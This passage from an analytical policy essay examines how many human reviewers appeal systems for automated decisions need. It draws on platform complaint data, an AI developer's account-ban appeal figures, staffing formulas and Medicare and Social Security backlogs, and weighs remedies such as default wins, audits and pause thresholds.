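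But the user must be able to make that objection. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's complaint systems on Facebook and Instagram broke the Act because they did not appear to let users explain their case or supply evidence. A reviewer would therefore have had little more information than the software used for the original decision.

Outside bodies handle a tiny fraction of these disputes. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, began work in late 2024 with start-up money from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board. By late summer 2025 it had received nearly 10,000 disputes, about a third of them within its remit, and issued more than 1,500 decisions. More than three-quarters of those decisions went against the platform, but that share includes cases the platform lost by default after failing to hand over the disputed content. The Commission put the share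 at 52% for all outside bodies' closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025.

Cost keeps the outside bodies small. Appeals Centre Europe initially charged the platform €95 per case and the user a refundable €5. At that price, sending it all 165 million complaints would cost platforms nearly €16 billion. It would be better used to check the platforms' own reviewers, as the veterans' court checked the Board of Veterans' Appeals. A random sample of rejected complaints would be more informative for this than the cases persistent users bring.

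### Account bans at an AI developer

AI developers also ban users in large numbers, and some publish the outcomes of their appeals. Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

| | Jul–Dec 2024 | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.1 million | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
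| Appeals | 36,000 | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.3 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Bans overturned | 1,500 | about 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans per 100 appeals | 4.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 10.6 |

Between the last two periods, appeals grew almost exactly as fast as bans, but successful appeals grew 25-fold. Because the share of bans appealed barely changed, the most likely explanations are that a larger share of bans were mistaken or that reviewers became more willing to reverse them. The totals in Anthropic's reports aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

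The bottom row isn't quite a reversal rate, since some appeals may still have been waiting when the period ended. The totals also don't show how many appeals a person read. Reading 398,000 appeals in six months, at five minutes each, would take about 40 full-time reviewers. Access is a smaller problem and easy to solve. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, so someone who can no longer log in can't reach it.

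### Whether software should decide appeals

Speed is the obvious argument for letting software decide. A claimant who waits 275 days for a hearing might prefer an imperfect answer tomorrow, especially if a judge remains available afterwards. Software would also treat identical files identically, while asylum seekers and disability claimants can get very different results from different judges. Human decisions are also often poor. Martin and colleagues cite federal figures for 2022 showing that nearly half of refusals of food aid under the US programme SNAP were wrong or lacked proper notice.

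The best argument for automation is that software can review refusals that nobody appeals. The invented careless agency wrongly refuses 120,000 people a year and rightly refuses 1,080,000. Suppose a second model re-examines every refusal and flags half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Human reviewers would then get 114,000 cases, made up of 60,000 wrong refusals and 54,000 right ones. That is about the same workload as the 116,400 appeals the agency already receives. If the reviewers reverse 90% of the wrong refusals they see, they would correct 54,000, twice as many as they do through appeals. Even a model that shares many errors with the first can be valuable if it only selects cases for reviewers and leaves the decision to them.

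A second model can't replace appeals, though. The 60,000 wrong refusals it misses are the ones on which both models fail, and the appellant may be the only person with evidence that the refusal was wrong. Rereading the file won't reveal that a claimant can't climb stairs if no one wrote it down. Consistency is also much less useful when the rule is wrong, as when Robodebt consistently issued unlawful debts. An agency that controls both models also faces the temptation to lower its reversal rate by changing a setting.

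The safest way to automate the final decision is to let software allow appeals but not reject them. If it finds that an income calculation was wrong, it can correct the payment the same day. Any appeal it doesn't allow stays in the queue for a human reviewer. This frees reviewers for the harder cases without taking a hearing away from anyone. Since nobody appeals an approval, the agency would need to check a random sample of the automatic ones. It would also need to tell reviewers that the remaining appeals are unresolved, or they may treat the software's failure to approve a case as a reason to refuse it.

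## Working out how much appeal capacity is needed

Even if software grants the easiest appeals, people have to decide the rest. The number of reviewers an agency needs depends on how many appeals arrive, how many each reviewer can properly decide, and how much of the reviewers' time the agency plans to fill:

reviewers = appeals a year ÷ (appeals per reviewer a year × share of time in use)

The invented careless agency makes 10 million decisions a year, refuses 1.2 million people and receives 116,400 appeals. A realistic workload for its reviewers comes from US disability hearings, where each available judge decided 1.91 cases per working day from October 2025 to July 2026, according to the Social Security Administration. That is about 470 cases over a full year, or about 435 per judge if judges who were away are counted too. At 450 appeals a year each, the agency needs 259 reviewers if they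 are always busy, or 288 if it plans to fill only 90% of their time.

Judges are a small part of the staff. The Social Security Administration's *Limitation on Administrative Expenses*, the running-costs chapter of its 2027 budget request, reports 83 completed hearings per full-time worker in fiscal 2025 and a target of 100 for fiscal 2026. At 100 hearings per worker, the 116,400 appeals would take 1,164 workers. Of these, 259 would decide cases and the other 905 would prepare files, schedule hearings and help write decisions.

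Based on the same budget, the division that runs the hearings spends about $211,000 per worker in fiscal 2026, or $2,100 per hearing, and a decision by a state agency costs about $650. These rough estimates leave out computer systems and head-office costs, and the hearings division also does other work. At these rates, the invented agency's appeals would cost $246 million a year, and each reviewer would cost about $950,000, including support staff.

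### Slack for chance and slack for surges

Reviewers who are always busy can't absorb a bad week. Managers of call centres and hospitals work out how many spare staff they need with the square-root staffing rule, which van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, explain:

staff = load + β × √load

The load, here 259, is the average number of reviewers who would be at work if no appeal had to queue. The manager chooses β, and a higher value means shorter queues. With β = 1, the agency adds 16 reviewers (the square root of 259) and employs 275. In the standard model, about 22% of appeals would then arrive when every reviewer is busy. With β = 2, the agency employs 291, and that share falls to about 3%.

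Larger systems need proportionally less spare capacity. A tribunal with enough work for 10 reviewers should add about 3 more, or nearly a third. The invented agency adds 6%, and an agency ten times its size would add 2%.

The rule assumes that people file independently and that the manager knows the average rate. In practice, managers forecast the rate from past data, and the forecasts are often wrong, as *Robust heavy-traffic approximations for service systems facing overdispersed demand* (2015) points out. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues add the typical forecasting error, σ, to the formula:

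staff = forecast load + β × √(forecast load + σ²)

If forecasts are typically wrong by 10%, σ is about the work of 26 reviewers, and with β = 1 the agency needs 289 reviewers. Planning for 90% use gives almost the same number, 288. Forecast errors may be larger than 10%. Requests for US disability hearings fell 28%, from 2,403 per working day in December 2025 to 1,741 in July 2026.

Zan, Hasenbein and Morton (2013), in *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty*, studied managers who must choose staffing before they know the arrival rate. In a large system, they usually end up with clearly too many staff or clearly too few, and random variation around the arrival rate matters only if demand is close to capacity. This variation matters even less for appeals than for telephone calls, because appellants need weeks to gather evidence anyway. An appeal system therefore needs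 spare capacity mainly to handle surges.

Suppose a batch of old cases produces 10,000 extra appeals at once. With 288 reviewers, the agency can decide 13,200 more appeals a year than it normally receives, so it clears the batch in about nine months. With 259 reviewers, it can decide only 150 more a year, so clearing the batch would take about 67 years.

### If the appeal rate doubles

Ten per cent slack isn't enough if appeals rise sharply. Suppose AI tools double the appeal rate, to 232,800 appeals a year, and the agency hires nobody. Its 288 reviewers can decide 129,600 a year, so the backlog grows by about 103,000 in the first year. Someone who files at the end of that year waits nearly ten months for reviewers to finish the cases ahead.

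Hiring takes time to increase capacity. Congress gave Medicare's hearing office extra money in March 2018. In *American Hospital Association v. Azar* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2018), the health department projected that the office's capacity would exceed its 2017 level by 23% in 2018, 42% in 2019, 108% in 2020 and about 122% after that. If the invented agency's capacity grew at the same pace from the start of the surge, its backlog would peak at about 122,000 after two years and would not clear until the fifth year.

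Medicare's projections held up well. By the end of 2021 the backlog had fallen by almost 88%, to 52,641 appeals, according to the American Hospital Association's *As a result of AHA lawsuit, HHS continues to reduce appeals backlog* (2022). The American Hospital Association (2022) reported that in September 2022, with 19,802 appeals left, the department told the court it probably couldn't reach zero by the end of the month. But filings had fallen sharply before the new judges arrived, and an agency that keeps receiving many appeals would not have that help.

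### Changing the assumptions

The result depends more on some assumptions than on others. The last two rows use the pace of disability judges in October 2025 and July 2026, extended over a year.

| Assumption | Appeals a year | Reviewers at 90% use |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 116,400 | 288 |
| Refusals rise from 12% to 13% of decisions | 126,100 | 312 |
| Appeal rate doubles | 232,800 | 575 |
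| Half the wrong refusals become approvals | 101,400 | 251 |
| Each reviewer decides 385 appeals | 116,400 | 336 |
| Each reviewer decides 509 appeals | 116,400 | 255 |

Halving the number of wrong refusals reduces the need for reviewers by only 13%, because people who were rightly refused file about three-quarters of the appeals. Accuracy is worth paying for because it spares people wrong refusals, but an agency shouldn't expect it to eliminate the appeals backlog.

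### Reviewers, second looks or audits

Twenty more reviewers and their support staff would cost the agency about $19 million a year. For the same money, it could recheck about 29,000 refusals before sending them out, if each check costs as much as a state disability decision. The table assumes, as before, that reviewers correct 90% of the wrong refusals they see.

| Use of $19 million | Cases examined | Wrong refusals corrected |
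|---|---|---|
| 20 more reviewers | 9,000 appeals | 2,100 |
| A second look at randomly chosen refusals | 29,000 refusals | 2,600 |
| A second look at refusals that software flags | 29,000 refusals | 13,700 |

The figure for reviewers applies only while appeals are going undecided, because once the agency keeps up, adding reviewers corrects no more errors. The figure for flagged refusals assumes a model that finds half the wrong refusals and wrongly flags 5% of the right ones. If its flags were no better than chance, spending on checking them would do only as well as spending on random checks. About a fifth of the people helped by checking flagged refusals would also have won on appeal. Even so, a good second look prevents about 3,400 appeals, which would take nearly eight reviewers to decide.

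An audit of 3,460 random refusals costs about $2.2 million and directly corrects only about 310 of them. It is worth the expense if it exposes an error that affects many cases. The faulty income calculation in the earlier example caused 20,000 people a year to be wrongly refused. It would account for about 57 cases in the sample, enough to notice if auditors record the cause of each error. Fixing it would prevent far more wrong refusals than any of the other options, though no agency can know in advance whether it has such a fault.

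On these assumptions, an agency should first hire enough reviewers to decide its appeals on time, because nothing else gives appellants an answer. It should also run regular audits from the start, since they are cheap. After that, spending on second looks probably does more good than spending on spare reviewers.

### Keeping capacity in step with decisions

An agency can staff its appeals properly and then double its refusals the next year. Several rules could prevent this or make it expensive, but agencies have tried only some of them.

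| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Continue or start payments while an appeal is late | In use for some benefits |
| Let the appellant win if a deadline passes | In use for some insurance appeals, a proposal for benefits |
| Charge the decision-maker for appeals or losses | In use for private firms, mostly a proposal for agencies |
| Review the gravest decisions automatically | In use in several fields |
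| Limit adverse decisions to what the appeal system can absorb | A proposal, though Medicare limits audits in other ways |
| Pause a system when errors pass a threshold | In Medicare's rules for its auditors, a proposal for most automated systems |

### Payment during the delay

When Social Security decides to end someone's disability benefits on medical grounds, the person can usually keep receiving them until a judge rules if they ask within 10 days of the notice. Congress introduced this in 1983, during the mass benefit reviews described earlier. People who lose may have to repay the money, although the agency can waive the debt. Social Security must also start payments if a judge has approved a claim but the agency hasn't made a final decision within 110 days. The claimant normally keeps that money even if the final decision is a refusal.

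These rules protect people from destitution, but they don't necessarily make the agency faster. Paying $1,000 a month to each of the 103,000 people waiting after the appeal rate doubled would cost the invented agency $103 million a month, compared with about $23 million for the 287 extra reviewers who would prevent the backlog. A government that paid for both from one budget would hire the reviewers. But Social Security pays its staff from an administrative account that Congress caps, about $14.8 billion in fiscal 2026, and pays about $1.7 trillion in benefits from other funds, so its hearing offices gain nothing if faster decisions save benefit money.

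About three-quarters of those provisional payments would go to people whom the agency had rightly refused. Paying everyone who appeals would also attract more appeals. Requiring repayment discourages weak appeals, but it also frightens people with good cases and leaves people who lose with debts they can't pay. The risk of making provisional payments is easier to justify for someone losing an existing income than for a new applicant, who does not yet rely on the money.

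Appellants bore part of the cost of delay in the Medicare backlog. Hospitals owed interest on disputed money that the department had not yet taken back. They asked the court to reduce the interest while their appeals were delayed, but the judge refused because a lower rate wouldn't necessarily shorten the delays.

### A win by default

In New York, an insurer that misses the deadline for deciding an internal appeal about medical necessity is treated as having reversed its denial. France has a similar rule for first decisions. Since 2014, two months' silence from a state authority has generally counted as approval, but there are many exceptions, including most requests for money. These rules show that letting people win by default when a decision is late is legally workable, but not that it makes decisions faster or better.

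A milder version lets the appellant skip a stage that misses its deadline. Hospitals could do this when Medicare's judges took longer than the 90 days allowed, but they lost their hearing before an independent judge, and many preferred to wait, according to the D.C. Circuit's *American Hospital Association v. Price* (2017). The health department argued in the same case that hard deadlines would encourage hospitals to file meritless appeals and hold out for a settlement.

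That objection is strong where most appeals lack merit. If the invented agency missed its deadlines at random, about three in four default wins would go to people it had rightly refused. In Medicare Advantage, where insurers at least partly overturn four in five appealed denials, a default win would usually match what a reviewer would have decided. An agency close to a deadline may also rush out refusals, so someone has to check the quality of decisions made just before the deadline. A default win is unsuitable where it would endanger others, for example by returning a licence to an unsafe doctor.

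The default can also favour the government. Under the Board of Immigration Appeals' new rule, an appeal fails if members don't vote to hear it within 10 days. This kind of default rewards the reviewing body for having too little capacity.

### Charging the decision-maker

Charging companies for each dispute gives them a reason to avoid disputes. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against banks and insurers, charges firms a fee for most cases beyond a small free allowance, even if the firm wins. In the EU, the out-of-court bodies that handle disputes with online platforms also charge the platforms. British financial firms have complained that claims companies file weak cases in bulk, knowing that a firm may pay a small settlement to avoid the fee. In 2025 the ombudsman began charging claims companies too.

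Medicare's recovery auditors used to receive their share of the money as soon as Medicare took it back from a hospital. Since October 2016 they have had to wait until the second level of appeal is over, according to *Recovery Audit Program Improvements* (2017) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The change did not end weak denials. In 2019 the auditors denied 35,000 claims. Hospitals and other providers appealed almost 20,000 of them and won at least partly in 56% of cases at the first level. RACmonitor's *RAC Review Reveals Glaring Shortcomings*, an article in a trade publication for providers, adds that one auditor lost over 91% of its appealed home health and hospice denials.

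Social Security's budget has something close to an internal charge for appeals. A dedicated fund of about $2.4 billion pays for checks on people who already receive benefits and for appeals against the results of disability reviews. The agency planned to increase full medical reviews from 401,000 in fiscal 2025 to 600,000 in fiscal 2026, so the fund should have to cover more appeals too. The arrangement is sensible if the agency sets aside enough for appeals that arrive a year or more after the reviews.

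Making government departments pay for appeals they lose, which British reformers call "polluter pays", is still mostly a proposal. The charge would take money from the budget the department needs for better decisions. Appeals are also a poor measure of fault. In the invented example, the careful agency makes a fifth as many mistakes as the careless one but would pay 71% as much if charged for lost appeals, because its clear letters help people who were wrongly refused to challenge the decision. Either agency could cut its bill by making its letters vaguer. A charge based on errors in an independent random sample of decisions would avoid this, and the careful agency would pay a fifth as much as the careless one.

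### Automatic review of the gravest decisions

Some decisions are too serious for review to depend on whether the person appeals. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, hospitals in England and Wales have long had to refer detained patients who go six months without a hearing to a tribunal. In Medicare Advantage, every denial that an insurer upholds goes to an outside reviewer. According to The Regulatory Review, ACUS's advice to federal agencies lists reviewing every decision as an option, alongside random and targeted samples.

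Suppose 24,000 of the invented agency's refusals (2%) cut off someone's only income. About 2,300 of those people would appeal anyway, so hearing all 24,000 cases would require about 21,700 more hearings and 54 more reviewers working at 90% of capacity. The agency could do this, but it would be expensive. Hearing all 1.2 million refusals would take nearly 3,000 reviewers.

Automatic review can still leave people waiting. California's Supreme Court reviews every death sentence automatically, and prisoners have often waited years just for a lawyer. Voters approved a five-year limit for these cases in 2016, but the court ruled the next year that the limit was a nonbinding goal. If the person doesn't take part, the reviewer may also have nothing new to consider and may only repeat the first decision, so an automatic review should include contacting the person and offering help.

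### Limiting decisions to appeal capacity

An agency could agree to issue no more adverse decisions than its reviewers can handle:

maximum adverse decisions = appeal capacity × share of time in use ÷ appeal rate

With 288 reviewers working at 90% of capacity and an appeal rate of 9.7%, the hypothetical agency could refuse about 1.2 million people a year. If the appeal rate doubled, it would have to hire more reviewers or cut its refusals to about 600,000 a year.

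Medicare limits how many records its auditors can request, but it doesn't base the limit on the number of judges. In an example from CMS (2018), the starting limit is 0.5% of the claims Medicare paid an institution in a year, or about 1,275 requests for a hospital with 255,000 claims. The limit then depends on how often auditors find overpayments, excluding findings the hospital overturns on appeal (CMS, 2022). McKnight's reports that a hospital with a denial rate of 3% or less gets no further requests for three 45-day periods, and that the highest limit is 5% of claims. These rules usefully link audit volume to appeals, because an auditor that loses appeals may be allowed to examine fewer claims.

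A limit also has to cover enough of the decisions that cause appeals. Medicare suspended most of the recovery audits for two years while it negotiated new contracts, but it still received 200,000 to 250,000 appeals a year and could decide only about 90,000. Limiting the audits alone would have left Medicare with over 100,000 more appeals a year than it could decide.

The main objection to a limit is that it can move the queue to the first stage. If an agency stops deciding new claims when its appeal system is full, people who would have been approved wait too. The limit should therefore apply to decisions the agency chooses to start, such as fraud checks, audits and benefit reviews. The formula also gives an agency a reason to discourage appeals, because halving the appeal rate doubles the number of refusals it may issue. An outside body could prevent this by setting a minimum appeal rate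 for the calculation.

### Pausing a system at a threshold

Medicare sets two thresholds for recovery auditors. An auditor whose accuracy falls below 95% gradually loses the right to request records. If its overturn rate at the first level of appeal reaches 10%, Medicare puts it on a corrective plan and can stop some of its reviews. But the overturn rate leaves out claims denied for missing documents and claims that the hospital corrected during the appeal, so the auditors could lose 56% of appeals in 2019 without necessarily breaking the 10% rule.

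Landau and colleagues recommend an off-ramp for government AI systems but don't specify how many challenges should lead an agency to use it. Reversals alone are a poor trigger, because they arrive late and depend on who appeals.

A random sample would be a better trigger. Suppose outside auditors check 300 refusals a month, at a cost of about $2.3 million a year, and the agency must pause further refusals if more than 15% of the sample are wrong. With a true error rate of 10%, the sample would almost never cause a pause by chance. If the rate jumped to 20%, the first monthly sample would cause one about 98% of the time. A rise to 13% would usually not cause a pause, so a lower threshold should start an investigation without pausing refusals.

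The pause covers only refusals, so people whose claims the system approves still get their money. But the pause is hard to defend when refusals protect someone else, for instance by keeping fraudulent accounts off a payment service. The operator then needs staff who can take over those decisions, and it should test that arrangement in advance.

### A full hearing or a timely decision

Full hearings and quick answers compete for the same reviewers. If the appeal rate doubles and every appellant still gets a full hearing, most will wait many months, and for some the result will come too late to help. Reviewers can keep up by spending half as long on each case, but they will miss facts that only come out when they question the appellant. The right balance depends on how much harm a wrong decision does and whether a later correction can repair it.

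Courts already distinguish cases in this way. The US Supreme Court required a hearing before stopping welfare payments in *Goldberg*, but not before stopping disability benefits in *Mathews*. English civil courts send most claims of up to £10,000 to a simpler procedure. Landau and colleagues likewise advise designers to decide how much contestability is enough for a particular field.

The design in the table is a proposal with invented numbers. It assumes that half of appeals concern small or easily corrected decisions, that a reviewer can decide 2,000 of these appeals a year from the written record (about 50 minutes each), and that one in five of these appellants goes on to a hearing.

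| Decision | Review | If the review is late | Cases | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small or easy to undo, such as a one-off payment | On paper, with a hearing on request for anyone who loses | The appellant wins by default | 58,200 appeals | 55 |
| Serious but mostly repairable, such as refusal of a new pension | Hearing | Provisional payments in cases of hardship | 55,900 appeals | 124 |
| Grave or hard to undo, such as ending someone's only income | Automatic hearing before the decision takes effect | Existing payments continue | 24,000 refusals | 53 |

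The agency would need 232 reviewers if they were always busy, or about 258 if they were busy 90% of the time. That is 30 fewer than in the original example, even though everyone facing a grave decision now gets a hearing. The reduction comes from the paper reviews. If half of the people in the paper-review group asked for a hearing instead of one in five, the agency would need about 301 reviewers, more than in the original example.

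The size of a payment is only a rough guide to the stakes. Losing $200 may be trivial for one person and mean eviction for another, so appellants should be able to ask for a higher level of review by briefly explaining their circumstances. The agency also has a financial reason to classify decisions as minor, so an outside body should set the categories. Auditors should hold full hearings for a random sample of the paper reviews to check them. If the hearings often produce a different result, those cases belong in a higher category.

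### What an operator should publish

Outsiders can repeat these calculations only if they have the numbers. At least every quarter, an agency or company should publish for each automated system:

- the number of decisions and the share that are adverse, broken down by the main rules and program versions
- appeals received, decided, withdrawn and conceded before a decision
- the backlog, the age of waiting cases and the time to clear them at the current pace
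- reversals and remands, counted separately and sorted by cause
- the error rate in a random sample, with the number of cases, the margin of error and the definition of an error
- the number of reviewers and support staff, and the typical time a reviewer spends on a case
- every shared error found, how many people it affected and how many of them have received a correction
- any threshold for pausing the system, and each time the system crossed it

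The Social Security Administration already publishes much of the workload data. Its *National Ranking Report By ALJ Dispositions Per Day Per ALJ FY 2025* (2025) ranks hearing offices by speed, and its *ALJ Disposition Data FY 2025* (2025) lists each judge's approvals and refusals. The judges' totals don't allow for time spent on other duties, according to an accompanying note. Such rankings can also push judges to work faster at the expense of accuracy if they are published without error rates.

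Agencies must be required to publish their appeal figures, because an agency that publishes voluntarily can stop at any time. The Social Security Administration stopped releasing detailed monthly hearing figures in September 2025, just before its hearing backlog grew by 30% in ten months.
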